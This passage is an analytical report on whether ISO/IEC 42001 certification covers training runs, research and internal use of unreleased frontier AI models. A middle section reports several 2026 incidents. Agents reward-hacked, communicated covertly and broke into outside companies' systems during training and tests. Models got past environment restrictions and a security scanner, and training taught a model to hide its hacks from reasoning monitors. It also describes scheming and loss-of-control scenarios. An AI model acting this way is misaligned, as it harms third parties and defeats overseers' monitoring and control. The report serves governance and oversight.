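# Does ISO/IEC 42001 certification cover training runs, research and internal use of unreleased AI models?

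## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate certifies, and the three activities in question

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. A company that follows the standard can hire an outside firm to audit it, and the firm issues a certificate if the company passes. Some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, hold and publish such certificates.

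An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover much less than everything a developer does with AI, because the developer decides what to submit for certification. A customer or official who sees the certificate may assume it covers everything. Coverage is most uncertain for work done before a model is released to the public, which is where some of the risk from frontier models arises.

### A standard for organisations

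ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which applies to an organisation rather than a product. A product standard for bicycle helmets, by contrast, sets how much impact a helmet must absorb, and a laboratory can test a sample against it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023) defines a management system as the interacting elements with which an organisation sets policies and objectives and runs the processes to achieve them. An AI management system, then, consists of the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its AI work.

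An auditor of such a system checks whether the company has a method for assessing the risks of its AI, whether staff use it, and whether the records show that they do. The auditor does not rule on whether a particular model is safe. Under clause 6.1.1, the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Two developers could therefore reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model and both conform to the standard.

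The rules on certificates reflect this distinction. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces those rules in a checklist that India's accreditation body, the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), uses to vet auditing firms. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The holder may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or imply that the certification applies to activities or sites outside its scope. An advertisement that calls a model "ISO 42001 certified" is therefore wrong, however wide the scope of the developer's certificate.

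### Clauses and controls

Clauses 1 to 3 of the standard contain preliminaries and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, explains that an organisation seeking certification has to meet all of them. They follow the order in which a company would build the system:

- **Clause 4, context.** The company works out what affects its AI work, who has a stake in it, and what role the company plays towards each AI system, for instance as producer, provider or user. It then sets the scope of the management system.
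- **Clause 5, leadership.** Top management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning.** The company designs a process for assessing AI risks, another for treating them, and a third for assessing the impact of its AI systems on individuals and society, including impact from foreseeable misuse.
- **Clause 7, support.** It provides competent people, other resources and documentation.
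- **Clause 8, operation.** It carries out the assessments it designed under clause 6 and records the results.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation.** It monitors the system, audits it internally, and has management review it.
- **Clause 10, improvement.** It corrects failures to meet the requirements and keeps improving the system.

The sequence is the same as in ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company that holds either certificate will find it familiar. Davies calls the standard "light on detail". Its introduction supports this description, stating that ISO/IEC chose to avoid specific guidance on management processes and leave companies to combine frameworks of their choice.

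Annex A lists more concrete measures, called reference controls. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a review before deployment or a log of a system's activity. According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the intended effect. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts 38 controls in nine areas.

| Area of Annex A | What the controls deal with |
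|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | An AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | Roles and responsibilities; a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | Records of the data, tools, computing and people an AI system needs |
| A.5 Impact assessment | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
| A.6 Life cycle | Responsible development, verification, deployment, monitoring, event logs |
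| A.7 Data | Acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | User documentation, reports of harm, notice of incidents |
| A.9 Use | Responsible use, in line with the system's intended purpose |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | Division of responsibility among suppliers, the company and customers |

Some areas have only a few controls. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the standard to a Singaporean testing framework, shows three under A.2 and two under A.3.

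A company may leave out a control, unlike a clause, if it can justify doing so, and it may add controls of its own. It records these choices, with reasons, in a document called the statement of applicability. Two certificates to the same standard can therefore be based on different sets of controls.

### Who writes, who checks and who certifies

SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, prepared the standard. Certification bodies, such as BSI in Britain or Bureau Veritas in France, audit organisations for a fee and certify them against it. ISO and IEC do not certify organisations themselves.

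Accreditation bodies, such as NABCB in India and UKAS in the United Kingdom, in turn check that certification bodies are competent and impartial. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, an international organisation of that name took over the roles of the International Accreditation Forum and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026, though the older names will still appear in documents for some time. Davies advises companies to choose a certification body registered with its national accreditation body. A certificate from any other firm lacks that outside check.

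The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, as NABCB sets out the procedure, the auditors obtain the company's documents, learn how its management system is designed, and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they examine whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. If the certification body decides to certify the company, that decision starts a three-year cycle. Auditors carry out surveillance audits within 12 months and again in the second year, and a recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. Throughout, the certification body may not advise the company on managing AI, because it would then be auditing its own advice.

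The certificate is a short document that names the company and its location, the certification body, the edition of the standard, the relevant dates, and the version of the statement of applicability on which the certification is based. The certification scope is the important entry for determining what a developer has had certified, because it describes the activities, products and services that the certificate covers. The rules forbid misleading or ambiguous wording.

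The certificate's scope is easy to confuse with the management system scope and the audit scope. The management system scope is the boundary that the company sets for its system under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001. The audit scope is the set of sites, units, activities and processes that the auditors examine in a particular audit. A single audit may examine only part of what the certificate covers, as long as all the audits together match the certificate's scope.

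Certification bodies have had rules specific to AI only since July 2025, when ISO and IEC published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, with requirements that include what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit must take. Certificates issued earlier predate these requirements, although later audits of the same companies may have applied them.

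CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. The endorsement notice in the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) confirms that CEN adopted the text without modification, so a European certificate rests on the same requirements as any other. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to make ISO/IEC 42001 a national standard. Adoption by CEN does not by itself give the standard legal effect under the European Union's AI Act. A company is presumed to comply with the Act only if it follows a standard whose reference the European Commission has published for that purpose in the Official Journal, and the European foreword to ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention the Act.

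### Models, AI systems and their life cycle

Most of the controls apply to an "AI system", so their scope depends largely on what counts as one. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its basic vocabulary from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022). It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people set. It defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data".

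That second definition is wide enough to fit a weather equation or a scale model of a bridge. AI developers use "model" more narrowly, for the trained set of parameters, which are the numbers a computer adjusts during training. A model in this sense is a component of an AI system. The file of parameters generates nothing by itself, but once engineers load it onto processors, with software that feeds it requests and returns its answers, the whole arrangement fits the definition of an AI system. That definition doesn't mention customers or release, so on a plain reading, a model that fifty employees consult through a private chat window is already part of an AI system.

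ISO/IEC 22989 also divides the life cycle of an AI system into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. ISO and IEC corrected the document in December 2025. The corrected text, which Slovenia's standards institute issued as SIST's *Information technology* (2026), keeps the same definition of an AI system and the same eight headings.

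### How a frontier model comes about

Capability research, the first of the three activities, is work meant to discover or extend what models can do, whether or not it leads to a product. Before training a frontier model, researchers train many small models to compare designs, data mixtures and training methods, and they use the results to predict what a much larger model could do. They continue to experiment while the large models are in training and after their release.

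The second activity is the training run, the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. The largest run is usually pretraining, in which thousands of processors work for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters until it predicts text and other data well. Along the way, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that they can test or even use. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards it for success at tasks, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant or an agent that can carry out work.

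Testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Around the same time, the developer's staff may start using it to write code or analyse experiments, and automated processes inside the company may use it without a person prompting it. This internal use is the third activity at issue. A model is released when it becomes available to someone outside the developer. Internal use can go on for months before then, and some models are never released.

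To illustrate the proportions, suppose a developer has 1,500 staff: 500 in product, 400 in training and infrastructure, 400 in research and 200 in other work. It pretrains a model in one 90-day run, then uses the model internally for 120 days before release. For simplicity, assume that internal use starts the day after pretraining ends and that further training and testing take place during the same 120 days.

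| Stage | Nearest stage in ISO/IEC 22989 | Timing at the invented developer | Activity at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Inception, or none | Continuous | Capability research |
| Pretraining | Design and development | Days 1 to 90 | Training run |
| Further training | Design and development | Within days 91 to 210 | Training run |
| Testing | Verification and validation | Within days 91 to 210 | |
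| Internal use | Deployment; operation and monitoring | Days 91 to 210 | Internal use |
| Release | Deployment; operation and monitoring | Day 211 | |

The three activities match the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 only approximately, because that standard is meant for AI systems of every kind. The match is weakest for experiments, since many of them produce a finding but no system, and it is hard to say when a finding's life cycle begins or ends.

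Outsiders can first use this developer's model 210 days after the training run begins. The 800 people in training, infrastructure and research make up more than half of its 1,500 staff. If the developer had only its product department certified, the certificate would cover a third of its staff. Internal use isn't confined to particular departments, since anyone on the staff might work with the unreleased model, including the product staff whom the certificate covers.

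### The question in two parts

The standard's wording is unclear on whether its requirements and controls apply to training runs, capability research and internal use when a developer includes them within the boundary of its management system. Clause 1 describes the intended user as an organisation "providing or using products or services that utilize AI systems", which sounds like a company with something on the market. Clause 4.1, however, requires the organisation to consider the AI systems that it develops, provides or uses, and the roles listed there include developers, testers and users. A frontier developer whose staff use its own unreleased model has at least two of those roles.

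The other part of the question is whether developers included these activities in the scope of the certificates they hold, and whether an outsider can tell from the certificate. The standard could suit a pretraining run well while a developer's certificate covered only its public chat service and programming interface. Conversely, a certificate might include "research and development" in its scope, but the controls, most of which are written for an AI system with an intended use, might still be of little relevance to an experiment meant to find out what a model can do.

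## What shows that risk arises before release

A certificate that leaves out training, research and internal use has an important gap only if much can go wrong there. Until recently, the case that it could rested mainly on argument, because developers published almost nothing about that work. In 2026, three developers described incidents in training, testing and internal use, including some in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

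Harm can arise before release in five main ways. An outsider or an employee may steal the model's parameters (weights). The model may learn harmful behaviour in training. Testers may find that it has a dangerous capability, such as defeating encryption. Agents working inside the company may do things that nobody asked for. AI may speed up AI research so much that people can no longer follow or control it.

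### The argument in 2025

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) argued that the companies developing the most advanced AI systems would first use them internally. Most of the writers worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They pointed out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and kept its speech model Voice Engine in-house for more than a year. Beyond a few such examples, they found very little public evidence of how companies use unreleased models, and they described part of their account as speculative.

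A developer normally trains a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but staff can use the model before that training, and researchers routinely experiment with versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also have access that customers' copies lack, such as to the company's computing clusters, its code, or the parameters of the next model. The developer is also under less commercial pressure to fix faults that customers don't see.

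One of the group's two scenarios, loss of control, begins with a model that schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Staff who don't know this use the model for AI research. The model helps to build a better one, which takes over more of the research and helps to build the next. As the cycle repeats, people do less of the work and check less of it, while the AI gains computing power and other resources that it could later use against its developers' wishes. Even without scheming, progress could become so fast and so hard to see from outside that governments would have no time to prepare.

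In the other scenario, a small group of people with sole access to rapidly improving AI accumulates power unnoticed, and democratic institutions fail, gradually or abruptly. Both scenarios assume that AI can take over much of AI research, and the first becomes much worse if scheming also goes undetected.

Stix and colleagues mention theft of weights only in footnotes, because they limited their report to the two scenarios. The thief might be a foreign state, a terrorist group or a competitor. An employee could also tamper with training data so that a hidden loyalty to that employee passes from one generation of models to the next. Twenty companies had already promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights. None of the 2026 cases below involves stolen weights, so this risk is still supported by argument rather than by an example. The argument is that a thief can run the model without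 the safeguards that are separate from the weights, such as filters and monitoring.

### Behaviour learned in training

The best-documented case began with training runs that OpenAI started in May and June 2026 for several research models it did not intend to release. One of these models later drove most of an attack on another company, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

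The first sign came on 8 May. An agent in a training run had a task that required files from the internet, which it could not access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent persisted and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through an internal service it shared with other agents. On 12 May, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were using what they had learned from one another to get onto the internet.

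When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that complicated forms of cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means that a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. Training strengthened the cheating because it sometimes earned rewards.

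Training can also teach a model to conceal what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported on 13 October that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Google estimated the effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During that run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

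These figures describe a model's behaviour in training, not damage to anyone. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so a training team that makes this mistake could weaken that check for everyone who later tests or uses the model.

It is less clear how far learned cheating spreads into other behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models consistently learned to cheat during training but seriously misbehaved in only some of the tests that followed. A developer that finds reward hacking in a training run therefore has reason to test the model further, but cannot conclude that the model is dangerous in general.

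### Break-ins during testing

OpenAI's agents did their worst damage in July, during tests of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to released models. Many agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

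Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No person directed any of this. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

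Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the break-in the next day. It had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and on 27 June the staff on call traced suspicious activity to a test but advised there was no need to stop it.

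OpenAI later found that running a model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software, which these tests lacked, could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The tests also ran without the monitors that read models' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

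OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation:

- Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. This took place over four runs.
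- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' conformity to what their developers intend. The misunderstanding explains how the models came to attack real systems, but not everything they did next. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in its written reasoning and continued. The research model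 stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic also missed some sessions in its review and found them later. Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that in one of these sessions, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in January.

Google had a similar case, which Schoon (2026) dates to May 2026 in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*. Google confirmed it in September, after an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*.

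An incident that Anthropic made public in April is weaker evidence of unwanted behaviour, because the test had instructed the model to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview left a restricted environment, wrote to a researcher and posted online about what it had done. The incident showed that the model could get out, but contacting outside systems and posting the details went beyond what leaving the environment required.

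### A dangerous capability found in testing

Testing can also reveal a danger without anything going wrong. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". The companies had already told the US government. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

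According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share them. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones.

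The only harm reported so far is confusion. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two US notices of 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, but the agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in the other. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

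This case makes the theft of model weights a more concrete worry. Someone who stole one of these models before release might be able to repeat the search, and neither the developers nor the government would control when.

### Internal use, and AI that does AI research

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. The model could work without supervision for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

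In one example, staff asked the model to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, and it found a significant improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, then posted the results on GitHub. In another example, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

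OpenAI suspended internal access, trained the model further, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, then restored limited access. It reports no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The harm was small. OpenAI lost control of a research result, which other people and at least one competing AI model then used to set new records.

The GitHub example also bears on the speed of AI research, since the model had discovered a better training method, which is a small version of the first step in the loss-of-control scenario. As for the later steps, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. This is one developer's assessment of itself at one date, and outsiders would find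 it hard to detect faster research inside a company.

### How long before release

In their accounts of these cases, the developers do not say exactly how long before the model's release they found each problem.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Release status of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training and break-ins | May to July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Main model never intended for release |
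| OpenAI: long-running model | Before 20 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | In limited internal use when disclosed |
| Anthropic: three incidents | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Two named Claude models and an internal research model |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January 2026 | After July 2026 | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Google: three companies | May 2026 | September 2026 | A Gemini model |
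| Google: training error | Before October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | Figures come from a small run outside any production model |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | "Recent months" | December 2026 | Unreleased when tested |

OpenAI never meant to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes Anthropic's research model as not intended for general release. Such models have no interval before release to measure, and a rule requiring developers to have safeguards in place by the release date would never apply to them.

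Developers may also discover an incident late. At OpenAI, agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and the alert came 54 days later, on 19 July. If agents at the invented developer with 1,500 staff first got out on day 100 and the alert took as long, it would come on day 154, 57 days before release on day 211. The whole episode would happen before release, when a certificate for released products alone might not apply.

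### Why release may still matter more

There is still a good case for concentrating on released models. Much of the recorded harm from AI follows release. A public chatbot can give bad advice to many people, and some users will try to use it for fraud or other crimes. Before release, the users are few and the company knows who they are. The invented developer has at most 1,500 such users and can withdraw access from any of them.

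Internal use can also make a model safer. OpenAI learned about its long-running model's failures because a small group was using the model under observation, and the company could suspend access at once. Without that stage, customers might have been the first to encounter the problem. The 2026 break-ins also did limited damage, mostly the theft of credentials, data and code.

Having few users mainly reduces the risk of misuse by people. In the break-ins, no user had asked for an attack on another company, and the risk depended on how many agents were running and what they could access. Anthropic's review alone covered more than 141,000 runs. Having few users also does little to prevent theft of model weights, because the thief need not be a user.

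Customers and journalists can see when a public product fails, but an incident inside a developer usually becomes known only if the developer detects and discloses it. Because of this uneven record, the available evidence cannot settle whether more risk arises before or after release. It does establish that a model can harm outsiders before release, or without ever being released.

### How often it happens

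The only usable rate comes from Anthropic's first review, which found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six involved the same task and target, so they were not independent. All six arose in environments run with one testing partner, and the review missed at least one other case, so the rate is best read as a minimum for a particular set of tests at one company.

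That rate can't be assumed to hold for training runs or everyday internal use, because the break-ins happened in tests that instructed models to attack computer systems, with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI has described examples of unwanted behaviour in internal use but has not published the number of sessions they came from. Two developers have findings in cryptography, but there is no count of how many searches they made.

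The number of known cases also depends on whether developers search for incidents and disclose them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper investigated. Similar break-ins at three developers within a year make it unlikely that the problem was peculiar to one company. Other developers may have reported nothing because they had no such incidents, did not search for them, or kept them private.

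## How the scope is set, and what limits the choice

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a developer choose almost freely which part of its work to submit for certification. The rules for certification bodies limit that choice more firmly. These rules apply most strongly to the training of a model that goes into a certified product, and only weakly to research that leads to no product or to a model that never leaves the company.

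### Which part of the company counts

Under clause 4.3, the organisation "shall determine the boundaries and applicability" of its AI management system and must document the result (ISO/IEC, 2023). It must first consider the issues that affect its AI work, identified under clause 4.1, and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties, identified under clause 4.2. It only has to consider these issues and requirements, so a developer that thought about its training runs and then left them outside the boundary could still meet clause 4.3.

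The definitions widen the choice further. Under a note to clause 3.1, if the organisation is part of a larger entity, "organization" refers only to the part within the scope of the management system. A note to clause 3.3 likewise limits "top management" to whoever directs that part. A product department can therefore be the entire "organization", with the head of product as its "top management". *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, also says that the organisation could be a single department.

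When the certificate covers a smaller organisation, the top management it covers also has less power. Suppose it covers only the product department, and an auditor finds that nobody there looks at what the model learned in training. The head of product can hold the model back, but cannot order the training team to change how it rewards the model or to keep better records. If the certificate covered the whole company, the same finding would go to the chief executive, who could order those changes.

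Clause 4.1 does not necessarily prevent a company from choosing a narrow scope. It requires the organisation to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and to determine its roles towards them. But if "organization" means the product department, the systems that the training department develops are not the organisation's own. The scope is supposed to follow from the organisation's context, but the scope also determines whose context that is. A sensible company would avoid this circularity by applying clause 4.1 to everything it does and then drawing the boundary. The standard doesn't require this, and its introduction states that the order of the requirements does not imply an order of implementation.

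Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the scope narrow. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), from an American certification body, reports that organisations generally scope their ISO certifications around customer-facing systems, because requests for the certificate usually come from customers. A wider scope tends to cost more too. The rules that NABCB reproduces require a certification body to consider the client's size, its complexity and the risks of its activities when it calculates the length of an audit.

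### Whether work without a product can be in scope at all

A developer's freedom to leave training or research out of the scope matters only if the developer could have included it. Clause 1 leaves some doubt about whether developers can, because it refers to products and services when describing who the standard is for, but to AI systems when describing its purpose.

On a narrow reading, ISO/IEC 42001 is about products and services, and development matters only as a step towards them. The best evidence is in clause 1, which twice identifies the standard's users as organisations that provide or use "products or services that utilize AI systems". A sentence between those two statements refers to helping the organisation to "develop, provide or use AI systems responsibly". On the narrow reading, that sentence describes how the standard helps organisations that already qualify, and doesn't add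 a new kind of organisation or activity. The requirement in clause 4.1 to consider an AI system's intended purpose also suits a product better than an experiment, whose purpose may be to find out what a model does.

On a wide reading, the standard covers development and the developer's own use in their own right. The argument is that clause 1 defines who the standard is for, and clause 4.1 defines what those organisations have to consider. Clause 4.1 refers to AI systems that the organisation has "developed, provided or used" and does not mention products. Its notes list developers, designers, testers and evaluators as AI producers, and users as AI customers. One note mentions the intended purpose of a system "to be developed or used", so the system need not exist yet, and a training run could count from its first day.

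Most published descriptions favour the wide reading:

- IEC (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006, the rulebook for certification bodies, as covering audits of "organizations that provide, develop or use AI systems". ISO (2025) refers to organisations "developing, deploying or offering" them.
- Accredia's *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026), from Italy's accreditation body, interprets the standard as requiring policies for risks throughout the life cycle, from the preparation of training data and the validation of the resulting models to the handling of unauthorised uses.
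- Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, writes for the Standards Council of Canada that the standard covers the AI an organisation "builds, buys or deploys".
- ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*, from an American accreditation body, gives producer, developer or provider, and user as examples of an organisation's role.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the narrow reading in print. Schellman comes closest, but it only describes what its clients usually do and adds that they are free to choose a broader scope. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples of AI producers.

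The wide reading is better for training and internal use. Even the narrow reading wouldn't exclude internal use altogether, because clause 1 covers organisations that *use* products or services as well as those that provide them. Staff who consult an unreleased model through a company chat window are using something very much like a service. Under a note in ISO/IEC 42006, one client can also be both an AI producer and an AI customer, which describes a developer that uses its own model.

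Coverage of capability research is less certain. The descriptions above are all about AI systems, and were probably not written with experiments in mind where researchers train a small model, measure it and discard it. If such an experiment produces an AI system in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989, the wide reading covers it. If it produces only a finding, the wording does little to settle whether it is covered.

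The wide reading allows a developer to include training, internal use and at least some research in the scope, but does not require it. The certification body decides whether they must be included.

### What the certification body has to check

The most direct limit is clause 9.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42006. As reproduced in NABCB's checklist, the clause requires the certification body to ensure that the client's certification scope "includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". The client proposes the scope, but the certification body should not accept one that leaves out a significant process.

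How much this requires depends on "significant", "relevant" and "the AI system", none of which the clause defines. "The AI system" most naturally means whichever system the client has put forward. On that reading, a developer that puts forward its public chat service has to include the significant processes behind that service, but doesn't have to put forward its other systems.

Clause 9.2.1.3 requires the certification body to ensure that the management system addresses its interfaces with services or activities that are not entirely in scope, and that the client's risk assessment includes those interfaces. The clause's example is facilities that the client shares with other organisations and on which the AI system runs. An interface is a point of contact, such as a shared computing cluster or the handover of a finished model. Assessing the risks at an interface involves much less than managing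 the work on the other side. For example, the product department might record the risk that a model arrives with undisclosed faults, and decide to test every model on receipt. Nobody would then have to examine how the faults arose in the training team's work.

Clause 9.1.3 requires the scope to include every significant process, but clause 9.2.1.3 assumes that some activities connected to the AI system will stay outside it. A developer that wants a narrow scope will prefer to classify a process as an interface, and the certification body has to decide whether to agree.

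ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bans misleading scope wording and overstating what is certified. These rules prevent a false description of the scope, but not a narrow scope. For example, a certificate for "provision of a chat service" isn't misleading merely because the company also trains models, but a certificate for "development of AI models" would be misleading if the auditors had no access to the training team.

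The audit team must also state in its report whether the certification scope is appropriate. An auditor who finds the scope too small can formally object there, although the rule includes no test of what is appropriate. The ban on advice means the certification body may not design a better scope for its client, but it can do preliminary work to identify what it will audit. In practice, it can reject a boundary and explain which requirement the boundary fails.

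The scope can change after certification. The client must promptly report changes in its organisation or in the scope of its operations, and it can apply to widen the certified scope, perhaps at the next surveillance audit. The certification body must remove any part of the scope that persistently or seriously fails the requirements. A research division with poor records could therefore lose its coverage while the rest of the certificate remained valid. The removal would be visible, because the developer would have to amend its advertising and the revised certificate would have to be distinguishable from the old one.

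### Pretraining, research and a model never released

Suppose a developer submits its public chat service for certification but leaves out the pretraining of the model behind it. Clause 9.1.3 seems to rule this out, because it would be strange to call the process that produces an AI system's main component insignificant or irrelevant to the system. The chat service's behaviour depends heavily on training, which can also introduce risks. In 2026, for example, training strengthened cheating by OpenAI's agents.

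The developer can reply that its product department should be able to treat its training department as a supplier. Many companies build services on a model they license from someone else, and they can be certified without bringing the supplier's training runs into their own scope. Schellman treats AI producers as part of the provider's supply chain, which the provider manages through the controls in area A.10. Under the note to clause 3.1, the training department isn't part of "the organization". The handover of the model would become an interface under clause 9.2.1.3, and pretraining would stay outside the scope.

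ISO/IEC 42006 does not clearly exclude this arrangement, but clause 9.1.2 requires the audit programme to identify the client's roles. A department that receives its model ready-made is an AI provider, and it could not consistently claim to be the model's producer as well. If its certificate mentions developing models, the supplier argument fails. The comparison with a real supplier is also weak, because a company that licenses a model usually cannot inspect or direct the supplier's training, whereas a frontier developer can do both whenever its management chooses. An auditor who took clause 9.1.3 seriously would probably require pretraining to be in scope, though another might accept the interface.

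Timing also affects what the scope covers. An auditor who visits the hypothetical developer on day 60 of the pretraining run will find a model that isn't yet part of any product. If the scope is "training and provision of models for the chat service", it covers the run. If the scope names the model now on sale, it won't cover the new model until that model replaces the old one, and by then the run is over.

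**Research with no product** is much easier to leave out. Clause 9.1.3 applies to processes relevant to the AI system, which excludes research that contributes to no system in scope. The case is less clear when researchers choose the data mixture or training method for the next commercial model, because that research is arguably a significant part of the model's design. A developer could include such work and leave out the rest of its research.

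The interface rule has more effect here because researchers often use the same computing clusters and code as the teams that train and run products. The clause gives shared facilities as an example. If a certified product ran on a research cluster like the one where OpenAI's agents gained administrator access, the product's risk assessment would have to account for the risk of similar access, although the research itself could remain uncertified.

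**A model that is never released** is outside a scope limited to products unless it is used for one of them, for example to write code for the chat service or to grade answers from the model that customers will use. The developer should then include that use in the scope or assess it as an interface, because it is part of a process relevant to a certified system. If the model is used only for research, clause 9.1.3 gives the certification body no reason to object to leaving it out. A product-only scope could have excluded the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face without breaking any rule.

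Schellman's advice on roles would not close this gap. Schellman suggests that a company that is both customer and provider should concentrate on its role as provider, since the supplier controls in A.10 will cover what it buys. That works for a company that buys its AI from others, but a developer that uses its own unreleased model has no outside supplier for those controls to cover.

### A list of controls that defines the scope

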